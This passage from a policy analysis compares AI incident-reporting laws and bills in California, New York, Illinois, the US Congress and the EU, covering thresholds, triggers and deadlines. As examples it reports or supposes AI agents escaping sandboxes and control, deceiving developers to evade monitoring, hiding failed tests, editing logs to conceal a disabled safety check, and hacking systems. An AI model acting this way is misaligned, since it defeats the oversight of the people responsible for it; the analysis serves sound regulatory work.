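Borrowing an existing reporting channel can work better than this. Israel's money-laundering authority tells banks and others to report suspicious activity involving generative AI or deepfakes. It kept its existing channel and changed what triggers a report, so it can also identify the AI cases afterwards. India similarly added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that companies must report to its cyber agency within six hours.

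These results deserve some caution because the study compares legal texts, and a well-worded duty may produce no reports. The study also leaves out the United States and China. More importantly, a country without a frontier developer has less reason to write a duty for one, and less ability to enforce it, whichever method it chooses. New channels did poorly too, since Kenya's is a commitment in a strategy and Japan's run inside the government. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires model providers to report serious incidents.

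The study suggests that a legislature that borrows a reporting channel has to rewrite its trigger, and that governments often neglect to. It doesn't show that borrowing is itself the cause of failure.

### Replies to the case for extension

The strengths of existing regulators mostly don't extend beyond their industries. Schwab and colleagues found 97 AI provisions in laws and guidance for particular sectors. Only four provide for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. A bank supervisor can require a bank to report that a model failed, but it usually can't require the model's developer, which has the logs, to explain why.

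Adding to existing law is not reliably fast, either. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, and more than four and a half years later no private company has to file under it. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it. The comparison is uneven because SB 53 applies to a handful of companies, while CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. But a reporting duty for a few developers would face the same delay if it were attached to a regime of that size, because it would have to wait for the larger regime to be ready.

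NHTSA could move quickly because it already had power over the companies and their products. CISA would need Congress to change who reports, which events count and perhaps what the agency can do with the reports. Making those changes would mean writing most of a new statute inside a law about a different subject.

A second difficulty is scale. Jaikaran reports that CISA expects more than 200,000 reports under CIRCIA. Eighty reports of AI agents escaping control would be about 0.04 percent of that total. They might be the most important reports of the year, but they could also be left waiting behind reports of ransomware. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, SB 53 at least requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports that developers send.

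A general-purpose model can also cause incidents that fall under several regulators. Suppose the same fault leads one company's agents to file false insurance claims, alter hospital records and crash a delivery robot. Each regulator would see one strange event in its own field. Schwab and colleagues found that no instrument in their twenty jurisdictions, including the EU's, creates a body to track incidents across sectors. A dedicated regime therefore does not solve the problem unless the legislature gives someone that task.

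A dedicated regime lets legislators answer all five questions together, for one small group of companies, but they can still answer them badly. SB 53 applies to the right companies, but it didn't cover the Hugging Face breach because its hacking provision requires physical harm.

A drafter can use a new statute for some parts of the regime and additions to existing law for others. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a federated system in which different bodies collect reports to a common standard and some reporting is mandatory. The paper predates the first US state law on frontier AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no earlier comprehensive analysis of when each institutional design is suitable, so any claim about the best arrangement is partly a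 guess.

Requiring frontier developers themselves to report incidents would probably take a new statute, because no existing US law requires all of them to do so. Existing law can cover much of the other reporting. Congress could copy CIRCIA's one-report agreements so that a hack by an AI agent needs only one filing. It could also let hospitals and carmakers keep reporting to their current regulators, and have those regulators pass on cases involving a frontier model.

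### Voluntary federal arrangements

The federal government has meanwhile put in place an agreement with the companies, a White House task force and a set of recommended practices, all from the autumn of 2026. None of these is a new statute or an extension of an existing one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of the White House Accord of 29 September: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Information passes up through the company to the board and no further, as none of the layers includes a duty to report incidents to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

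At its first formal meeting in October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents, Hoefer reports. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, has called incident reporting a central priority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* adds that the task force is considering making reporting mandatory. Its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump created it on 4 October.

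The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA released the practices on 16 October. The practices are the most useful part for a drafter because the agencies had to define their terms. A "control incident" is an agent's significant and uninstructed breach of its operator's controls. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The AI system is the source of these incidents, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident.

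That difference lets the definition cover much more than hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' examples, which include an agent that contacts outsiders without permission, makes unauthorised payments or misuses physical machinery. Anthropic's visa forms and its false police tip would seem to fit this definition but would be hard to bring under CIRCIA.

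The definition leaves out misuse. If an attacker plants hidden instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count as a control incident. This is reasonable because a model that has been deceived needs a different fix from one that departs from its instructions. But a statute that copied the definition would need another clause to cover criminal misuse. NIST may eventually supply the wording. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plan to update its general guidance on incidents, with one part on cybersecurity and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

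Measured by the five questions, the practices start well. They are written for organisations that train and test advanced agents, and they cover events that cause no harm. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers are asked to share details of control incidents and near misses with specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA, which are probably the best-informed recipients in the federal government.

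Existing law gives weak protection to companies that report incidents voluntarily. Mascellino notes that an existing programme can shield the information they give CISA from public disclosure. That does not protect them from prosecution. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that on 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will organise criminal and civil enforcement and serve as the department's main contact with the White House task force. A careful lawyer will assume that anything a developer tells either task force may reach the other.

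The practices also do little for the people affected by incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises them for addressing only the organisations that run the agents. By the executive's count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Mitiga has a commercial interest because it sells security products to potential victims, but the criticism is fair.

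Voluntary reporting also depends on developers trusting the government, which has lost some of that trust. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a weakness in their safeguards that the company considered narrow. Access returned on 30 June. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames the lack of standard processes and shared facts, and calls the result a "pickup game". After this episode, a developer may hesitate to volunteer the next weakness it finds, because it can't predict whether the government will call to discuss the problem or force it to withdraw the model.

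Still, the voluntary route has one advantage over any statute because the agencies can revise a definition in weeks. Congress could use the practices as a trial, see which events developers report under them, and then enact the definitions that work. To make that possible, NIST and the NSA would have to count the reports they receive and publish the totals. A low count would be hard to interpret, because companies are free not to report.

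## Deciding who must report and which events count

A legislature that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents has to define who counts as a frontier developer and which events they must report. California, New York and Illinois define both in nearly the same words. The EU and two bills in Congress differ from them, mostly in which events count.

### Computing thresholds and their alternatives

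The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later work as well as the first training run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all count operations this way. The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year, and lists criteria for them. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Computing power does well on the first two criteria. The third is harder to meet because only the developer has the training logs, though outsiders can estimate the computing power used from the chips and electricity.

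The bigger problem is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so a given ability needs fewer operations each year. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2029, well below the threshold. A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the ability with a fraction of the computing. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

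Under the July House text of the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but can only raise it. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out this restriction. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because ordinary companies will eventually cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A drafter could allow both by writing "adjust" instead of "increase", and keep the bill's requirement that developers get at least 180 days' notice of a change.

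The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, sets no fixed numerical threshold. (GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477, introduced on 25 June.) The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds", giving particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable. This could cover a small but dangerous model. However, developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so they couldn't be sure in advance whether the law applied, and a company that tested less might stay outside it for longer. Nobody would have to report until the Secretary finished the rule, and CISA's long delay with CIRCIA suggests that this could take longer than planned.

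A computing threshold works better if the regulator can also designate individual models below it, as the EU AI Act already allows the Commission to do. Most developers would know from the start whether they had to report, and the regulator could still cover an exceptional smaller model.

### The company or the model

Under the state laws, a company that trains one frontier model becomes a frontier developer, but it has to report only incidents that involve its frontier models. California and Illinois encourage reports about other models but don't require them.

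In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models. If Anthropic trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required a report of the incident, however much harm it caused.

There is a similar gap during training. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but the law defines a frontier model by the computing power that was used to train it. On a literal reading, a model that causes an incident a third of the way through training may not be a frontier model yet. The simplest fix is to require the company to report incidents involving any general-purpose model it trains or runs.

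That would still leave out companies that modify other people's models. SB 53's definition depends on the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that downloads an open frontier model and strips out the safeguards is probably not a frontier developer. Moran's bill would include a company whose changes bring a model up to the Secretary's threshold.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing research. SB 53 has no such exemption and no express geographic limit, so it may reach developers outside California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

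### Revenue and spending tests

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Developers above the law's second threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. SB 53 lets the Attorney General fine only these developers for failing to report.

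New York has the same arrangement as California. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's original act defined large developers by computing power. The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold.

A well-funded start-up with no sales therefore has a duty to report but faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to. For example, a laboratory could raise $5 billion and spend two years training a frontier model before its first sale. Its model may be just as dangerous as a competitor's, and the laboratory must tell California if the model deceives its developers in a way that the law makes reportable.

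The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A company has to pass both tests to move up a tier.

| FRONTIER Act tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Incident reports; a public report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also a published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and summaries of internal-use risks |
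| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The start-up would now face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report, because the fines apply to all three tiers. But it would escape the framework, audit and registration requirements. It has spent five times the amount needed for the second tier but doesn't qualify because it has no revenue. If the sponsors want to reach companies like this, they could replace "both" with "either" or drop the revenue test from the second tier.

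The FRONTIER Act's spending test also has a gap. If a retailer with $600 million in annual revenue spent $300 million to train a single frontier model, California would treat it as a large developer, but it would stay in the FRONTIER Act's bottom tier. This matters less for incident reporting, because the retailer would still have to report incidents and could be fined.

Revenue tests make more sense for audits and frameworks, which cost a lot every year, than for incident reports, because a small company with no incidents has almost nothing to file. A law that covers only incident reporting can leave out the revenue test.

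### Triggers that need harm

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authorisation, changes them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the way it does so shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception in a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

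New York and Illinois use the same four. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The wording here comes from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so a drafter should compare it with the signed version.

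In these laws, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

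The words "single incident" could be hard to apply when harm is spread across many people. If AI agents stole $100 each from 20 million people, the loss would be $2 billion, but the developer's lawyers could call it 20 million small thefts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists how to count such harm as an unsettled question.

The injury requirement makes the weights trigger almost useless. After a theft, the developer doesn't have to report unless someone gets hurt, and by then copies may be anywhere. The developer may never learn of an injury, since a criminal who uses a stolen model has no reason to tell its maker. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, better definition, which covers any foundation model and includes theft of weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". Stolen weights are arguably lost property. But this wider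 definition only helps to determine which employees the chapter protects, and doesn't require anyone to file a report.

Deception is the only one of the four triggers that doesn't require harm. It does require a materially increased catastrophic risk, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. A coding model that hides a failed test from an engineer has deceived its developer, but few companies would volunteer that this made 50 deaths more likely. A significant incident can also meet none of the four triggers, as with the Hugging Face breach, which California judged to be below its threshold.

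The EU AI Act also waits for harm but sets the bar much lower. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

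A single death meets the definition, whether the model acted outside human control, helped a criminal or made a mistake. The American laws have no equivalent of the fundamental-rights clause. The definition leaves out near misses, but the Code of Practice goes slightly further for companies that sign it. Its reporting schedule includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights.

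### Triggers that need no harm

The FRONTIER Act starts from California's four triggers and removes the injury requirement from two of them, so a developer would have to report any unauthorised access to its weights and any loss of control. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the list of catastrophic risks. It keeps the deception trigger as California wrote it.

"Loss of control" is now the most important phrase in the definition, but the bill doesn't explain it. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, only repeats the phrase. A broad reading would include any model that leaves its test environment, even briefly, while a narrow one would include only a model that its developer can't stop. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, seems to have had the broad reading in mind, since her statement in the press release from Jay Obernolte's office mentions a model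 that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. But a court doesn't have to follow a press release, and developers will prefer the narrow reading. Congress could settle this by borrowing the definition of a "control incident" from the October federal practices.

By contrast, the bill's weights trigger is clear but too broad. If a contractor opens the wrong folder and gains unauthorised access to model weights, that would seem to require a federal report. Moran's bill is more careful about attempted theft, covering only attempts that the developer reasonably thinks had a credible prospect of success. A similar qualifier for minor internal access would reduce unnecessary reports.

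Moran's definition is the widest of all, and much of it concerns how models behave and what they can do. Its list of reportable activity includes:

- behaviour that suggests a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain access without permission;
- the theft or compromise of weights, including a model's own attempt to copy itself out;
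- abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this has serious implications for security or safety;
- near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented a serious risk from any of these.

The Secretary could add more by regulation.

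The ability triggers don't really describe incidents. An ability has no obvious date, and a developer can't tell from the bill whether to report it once or again for each new model that has it. Governments have good reasons to want this information, but it fits better in a report that the developer files before each release.

The near-miss clause is more useful. It applies only when something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, such as a third party's action or a user's incompetence. The clause covers a runaway agent stopped by a hospital's firewall, because the developer's controls failed, but not one stopped by the developer's own alarm. That is a sensible division for a mandatory rule, although people could also learn from cases where a control worked only on the fourth attempt.

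### Training, testing and internal use

The American definitions don't depend on whether the developer has released the model. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, and each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. New York and the FRONTIER Act require the same information. The EU's duties, by contrast, probably don't apply to a model the developer never releases.

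The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one that somebody makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce. Courts usually read such phrases broadly, but a lawyer could still argue that the definition excludes a model in training because it has not been used in commerce. Adding "including during training and testing" to the definition would settle the question.

Reporting rules need some exception for tests. Developers deliberately provoke deception and sabotage to see what a model can do, and a duty to report every successful attempt would discourage careful testing. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt deception only if the developer designed the test to elicit it, so the exemption wouldn't cover a model that lied to its developer during a test of its hacking ability. The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption for loss of control, so a company might have to report a model that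 escaped in a test designed to see whether it could.

Moran's exception for tests has three conditions: the test alone produced the behaviour, the model isn't in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in real use. The last condition is right in principle, but the developer has to predict how its model will behave before it knows whether it must report.

### Five invented events

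The examples below illustrate the differences. In each one, every developer and model is over the relevant threshold, and the models are on sale unless otherwise stated.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox escape.** During a hacking test, a model gets onto the internet and reads one public page before an engineer stops it. | No | No | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | Probably |
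| **Hidden tampering.** A model that only staff use edits its logs to hide that it switched off a safety check. | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | As in the states, unless it is also a loss of control | Yes |
| **Failed attack.** A criminal uses a model to build a serious attack on a water utility. It fails only because the pumps are down for repairs. | No | No | No | Yes |
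| **Stolen weights.** An intruder copies a model's weights. Nobody knows of any later harm. | No | Probably, under the Code | Yes | Yes |
| **Fatal error.** A hospital's AI agent misreads a record and changes a dose. One patient dies. | Only if the error is a loss of control | Yes | Only if the error is a loss of control | Probably not |

The state laws don't clearly cover any of the five events. The FRONTIER Act clearly covers only the stolen weights. Moran's bill covers events without harm best, but it probably doesn't cover the death, because the model made a mistake rather than evading anyone.

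The FDA's reporting rules mostly don't cover general-purpose models. This weakens one reply that supporters of the American texts could make, that medical regulators should deal with medical errors. A drafter could add the EU's trigger for death or serious injury to the FRONTIER Act's list with one line of text.

### What nine industries show about near misses

The best evidence for including near misses comes from older industries. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim study US incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the literature to identify seven design choices, including a system's purpose, who reports to whom, and how close to harm an event must come to count. They then selected reporting systems from the nine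 industries and sorted them by these choices.

Wei and Heim hand-picked reporting systems from industries where reporting is well established, so their study is better evidence of which practices are common than of which ones work. They also exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so the study is less useful on the theft of model weights.

Two medical sources give figures on near misses. Mansouri and colleagues (2016) found in a hospital study that 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 percent did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1 percent did major harm. Shojania and colleagues (2001) estimated that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

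The hospital study implies between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one, far fewer than the other figure of 300. If frontier developers had ten harmful incidents a year, the lower ratio would mean about 45 near misses and the higher one 3,000. Part of the difference may be that hospital staff don't report most near misses, and 300 is an upper estimate. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and Wei and Heim claim only that near misses may be similarly valuable if the proportions are similar. But even at the lower ratio, a law that required reports only of harmful incidents would miss about four fifths of all incidents.

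### The risk of too many reports

One objection to wide triggers is that they would overwhelm the receiving body with reports. Moran's first trigger, for example, is behaviour that suggests an attempt to get around safeguards. A first scan of Anthropic's records flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If one in a thousand of those contained such an attempt, that company alone would have to file 9,200 reports. Most would be trivial, and a small staff could easily overlook a serious one.

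A common approach is to require reports only of severe events and make all other reporting voluntary. Wei and Heim find roughly this pattern in other industries, where mandatory rules generally apply to serious harm and near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would have NIST set up a voluntary system for reporting AI flaws, including accidents and misuse, according to Quiver Quantitative's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

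Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. NASA's aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Frontier AI looks more like rail, because its developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. Wei and Heim also question whether voluntary reporting would work for frontier AI. They cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers file 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to, which suggests that companies report mainly when they must.

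A voluntary channel is more useful to people outside the companies. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act let members of the public report incidents, but perhaps few will. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 percent told a government agency. Customers who see an AI agent misbehave will probably complain to the seller too, so a statute could require developers to pass on credible complaints about reportable events.

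A narrow mandatory rule also has to be hard to avoid. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that when some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, companies didn't disclose breaches even if thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. SB 53's injury requirement for stolen weights looks like a similar loophole. Vague wording can also help companies avoid disclosure. When federal rules left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the fault it had denied.

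Putting all near misses in the voluntary channel would therefore lose too much. A better split is to require a prompt, individual report for a short list of events, whether or not anyone is hurt:

- a death or serious injury to which a model materially contributed;
- the theft of model weights, or an attempt that came close;
- a model's unauthorised action on a system outside the developer's control;
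- deception that defeats the developer's monitoring in real use.

Developers could report lesser near misses as a periodic count, grouped by cause. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already require large developers to send summaries of internal-use risks about every three months, so they could send the count with those summaries. Smaller developers could send theirs once a year.

The statute should also specify how to count repeated failures, which Sidhu and colleagues list as another open problem. One workable rule is for developers to cover all events with the same cause in a single report and update it as they find more. Under this rule, the 19 visa applications that Claude reportedly submitted in August 2025 would need only one report if they had the same cause.

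## Setting deadlines, report contents and record-keeping duties

After defining reportable events, a legislature must also specify how soon a report is due, what it must contain and which records the developer must keep. The American laws and bills are fairly detailed about deadlines, but most require very little information in the reports, and they hardly mention records.

### The deadlines

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's public database of AI laws, reproduces the statute. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes a single deadline that shortens from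 15 days to 24 hours, which obscures the change of recipient. A company relying on that summary might send its urgent notice to the Office of Emergency Services rather than to an authority such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act cuts the ordinary deadline to 72 hours and keeps the 24-hour notice, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The FRONTIER Act sets the same two deadlines. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Moran's bill would allow up to seven days. The Commerce Secretary could shorten that deadline and would have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing dangers.

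The House text of the FRONTIER Act contains what looks like a drafting mistake. The duty to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours applies "except as provided in" the next paragraph, which covers imminent risks and names only a law enforcement agency as the recipient. Read literally, the bill might let the most urgent incidents go unreported to the office it creates to deal with them. Congress could fix this by requiring the 24-hour notice of imminent risks in addition to the ordinary 72-hour report. It could also let developers notify public safety agencies, as the two states do, since police may not be the right recipients for a report about a pathogen.

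The EU has two reporting schedules that are easy to confuse. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems report to national authorities, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious incidents. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A drafter who wants to copy Article 73 should work from the amended Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes.

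Frontier developers mostly need the other schedule, in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code's text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, repeats Article 73's figures and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers have ten days to report a death but only two to report a damaged power grid, probably because a disruption can keep spreading while officials wait for the report. But a model that has contributed to one death may soon contribute to another, and the Code's schedule has no equivalent of the American 24-hour notice.

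| Text | Ordinary deadline | What starts it | Follow-up reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Optional |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Developer can amend "as necessary" |
| Moran's bill | Up to 7 days | Knowing, or reasonably believing, that it occurred | Required |
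| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Required |

Developers may not have to meet every American deadline separately. California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to their own or stricter, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. New York requires the developer to send it a copy of the federal report at the same time as the federal filing.

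For learning from incidents, any of these deadlines would be a large improvement on waiting for media reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media accounts, and found an average delay of 170 days. Journalists and database editors probably caused some of that delay, so it doesn't measure how slowly companies act. Compared with 170 days, the difference between three days and 15 is small, but it matters much more when officials could still stop the harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was over within three days, so even a 72-hour deadline that began with the first intrusion could have expired after the agents had finished.

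### What starts the deadline

A company largely controls when it makes a "determination", because it decides when its lawyers finish and its committee meets. "Facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" is a better test because an official can look at the messages and logs staff had on a given day and ask what a sensible person would have concluded. Moran's wording, "knows, or reasonably believes", is slightly weaker because a company could argue that nobody there had formed the belief.

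The RAISE Act starts the reporting deadline at either a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, without stating which governs. The sensible reading is whichever comes first, because reasonable belief nearly always precedes determination and would otherwise have no effect as a trigger. New York's legislators could remove the doubt by adding "whichever comes first" to the text.

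California's law does not define "discovering", the event that starts its 15-day reporting deadline. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly misstates the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". If that were the rule and it covered the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, the report would have been due 57 days before Anthropic knew about the tip.

None of the American texts specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. In the Hugging Face case, the staff who saw the first warning signs in May were apparently not the people who handled the alerts in July. The first person to know may also work outside the safety team. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A statute could say that a developer knows whatever its security, safety and customer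 support staff, including contractors, know.

Automated alerts make it harder to decide when a developer knew about an incident, because if a monitor flags a dangerous session and nobody reads the alert, the developer has arguably learned nothing. A drafter could treat the developer as knowing about an alert 24 hours after it appears, whether or not anyone has opened it. This rule should apply only to alerts in the developer's own top category, since a first scan can flag millions of transcripts and it would be absurd to treat the developer as knowing about them all. Companies might then put fewer alerts in that category. Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines suggest a partial answer, which is to log every change to alert thresholds and forbid filters that hide severe alerts.

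### One incident under three deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, an agent running on a commercial frontier model breaks into a hospital's network. It ignores its operator's commands to stop, an infusion pump shuts down, and a patient suffers an injury before the hospital cuts the connection. For simplicity, assume that California's law, New York's law and the EU Code all apply. The developer learns about it gradually:

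- **Hour 5:** An automated monitor flags the session. Nobody reads the alert.
- **Hour 26:** An engineer reads it and sees that the agent broke into a hospital. She doesn't know about the patient.
- **Hour 50:** The hospital calls to say that a patient is hurt. Security staff match the hospital's records to the agent's session.
- **Hour 194:** After six days of legal review, a committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

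The table shows the hour at which each report would be due, depending on which event starts the deadline.

| Starting event | New York (72 hours) | EU Code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer reads the alert (hour 26) | 98 | 146 | 386 |
| Hospital calls (hour 50) | 122 | 170 | 410 |
| Committee decides (hour 194) | 266 | 314 | 554 |

The Code's five days probably start at hour 26, because a break-in can be a serious cybersecurity breach even if it injures no one. In the two states, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so the engineer's discovery isn't enough. New York's 72-hour deadline should start with the hospital's call and end at hour 122. A company that relied on the word "determination" would claim to have until hour 266. That would add six days to a three-day deadline, and the New York report would arrive five days after the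 EU one.

California's report would be due at hour 410 (17 days after the break-in) if the hospital's call counts as discovery, and at hour 554 (23 days) if the committee's decision does. The FRONTIER Act covers a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so its 72 hours would probably start when the engineer reads the alert and end at hour 98.

The 24-hour notice might never apply, because the hospital has disconnected the agent and the developer could reasonably say that the danger has passed. If the same agent still had access to a second hospital, the notice would be due 24 hours after the developer discovered that risk, but the deadline rules don't require the developer to look for it.

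The company could therefore delay in several ways that are lawful, or at least arguably so. It could leave the alert unread, the engineer could pass her finding to the lawyers without asking the hospital whether anyone was hurt, or the lawyers could schedule the committee for the following week. A drafter could close most of these gaps by counting the deadline from the earliest reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and by requiring the company to ask promptly about harm once staff confirm that an agent has entered someone else's system.

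### Reporting in stages

A short deadline makes mistakes in a report more likely, which will worry companies' lawyers. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A cautious company may still prefer to wait until it is certain. It has less reason to wait if the law requires a short provisional notice first and an explanation of the causes later.

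The Code of Practice already works roughly this way. A developer files an initial report, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer must note any missing information in the report. Moran's bill also requires supplemental reports, whereas California and New York only permit them. Under the state laws, a company could file a few sentences at the 15-day or 72-hour deadline and nothing more.

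The Code's final report has a weak point, because an incident counts as resolved only after the developer has adopted corrective measures. A company that never finishes the repair keeps filing updates and never owes the final account. A statute could combine the stages with an outer limit:

1. **First notice**, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if the danger is continuing. It should take about an hour to write.
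2. **Fuller report**, 15 days after the first notice, with a timeline, the known harm, the suspected causes and the steps taken so far.
3. **Updates**, every four weeks until the developer has fixed the problem.
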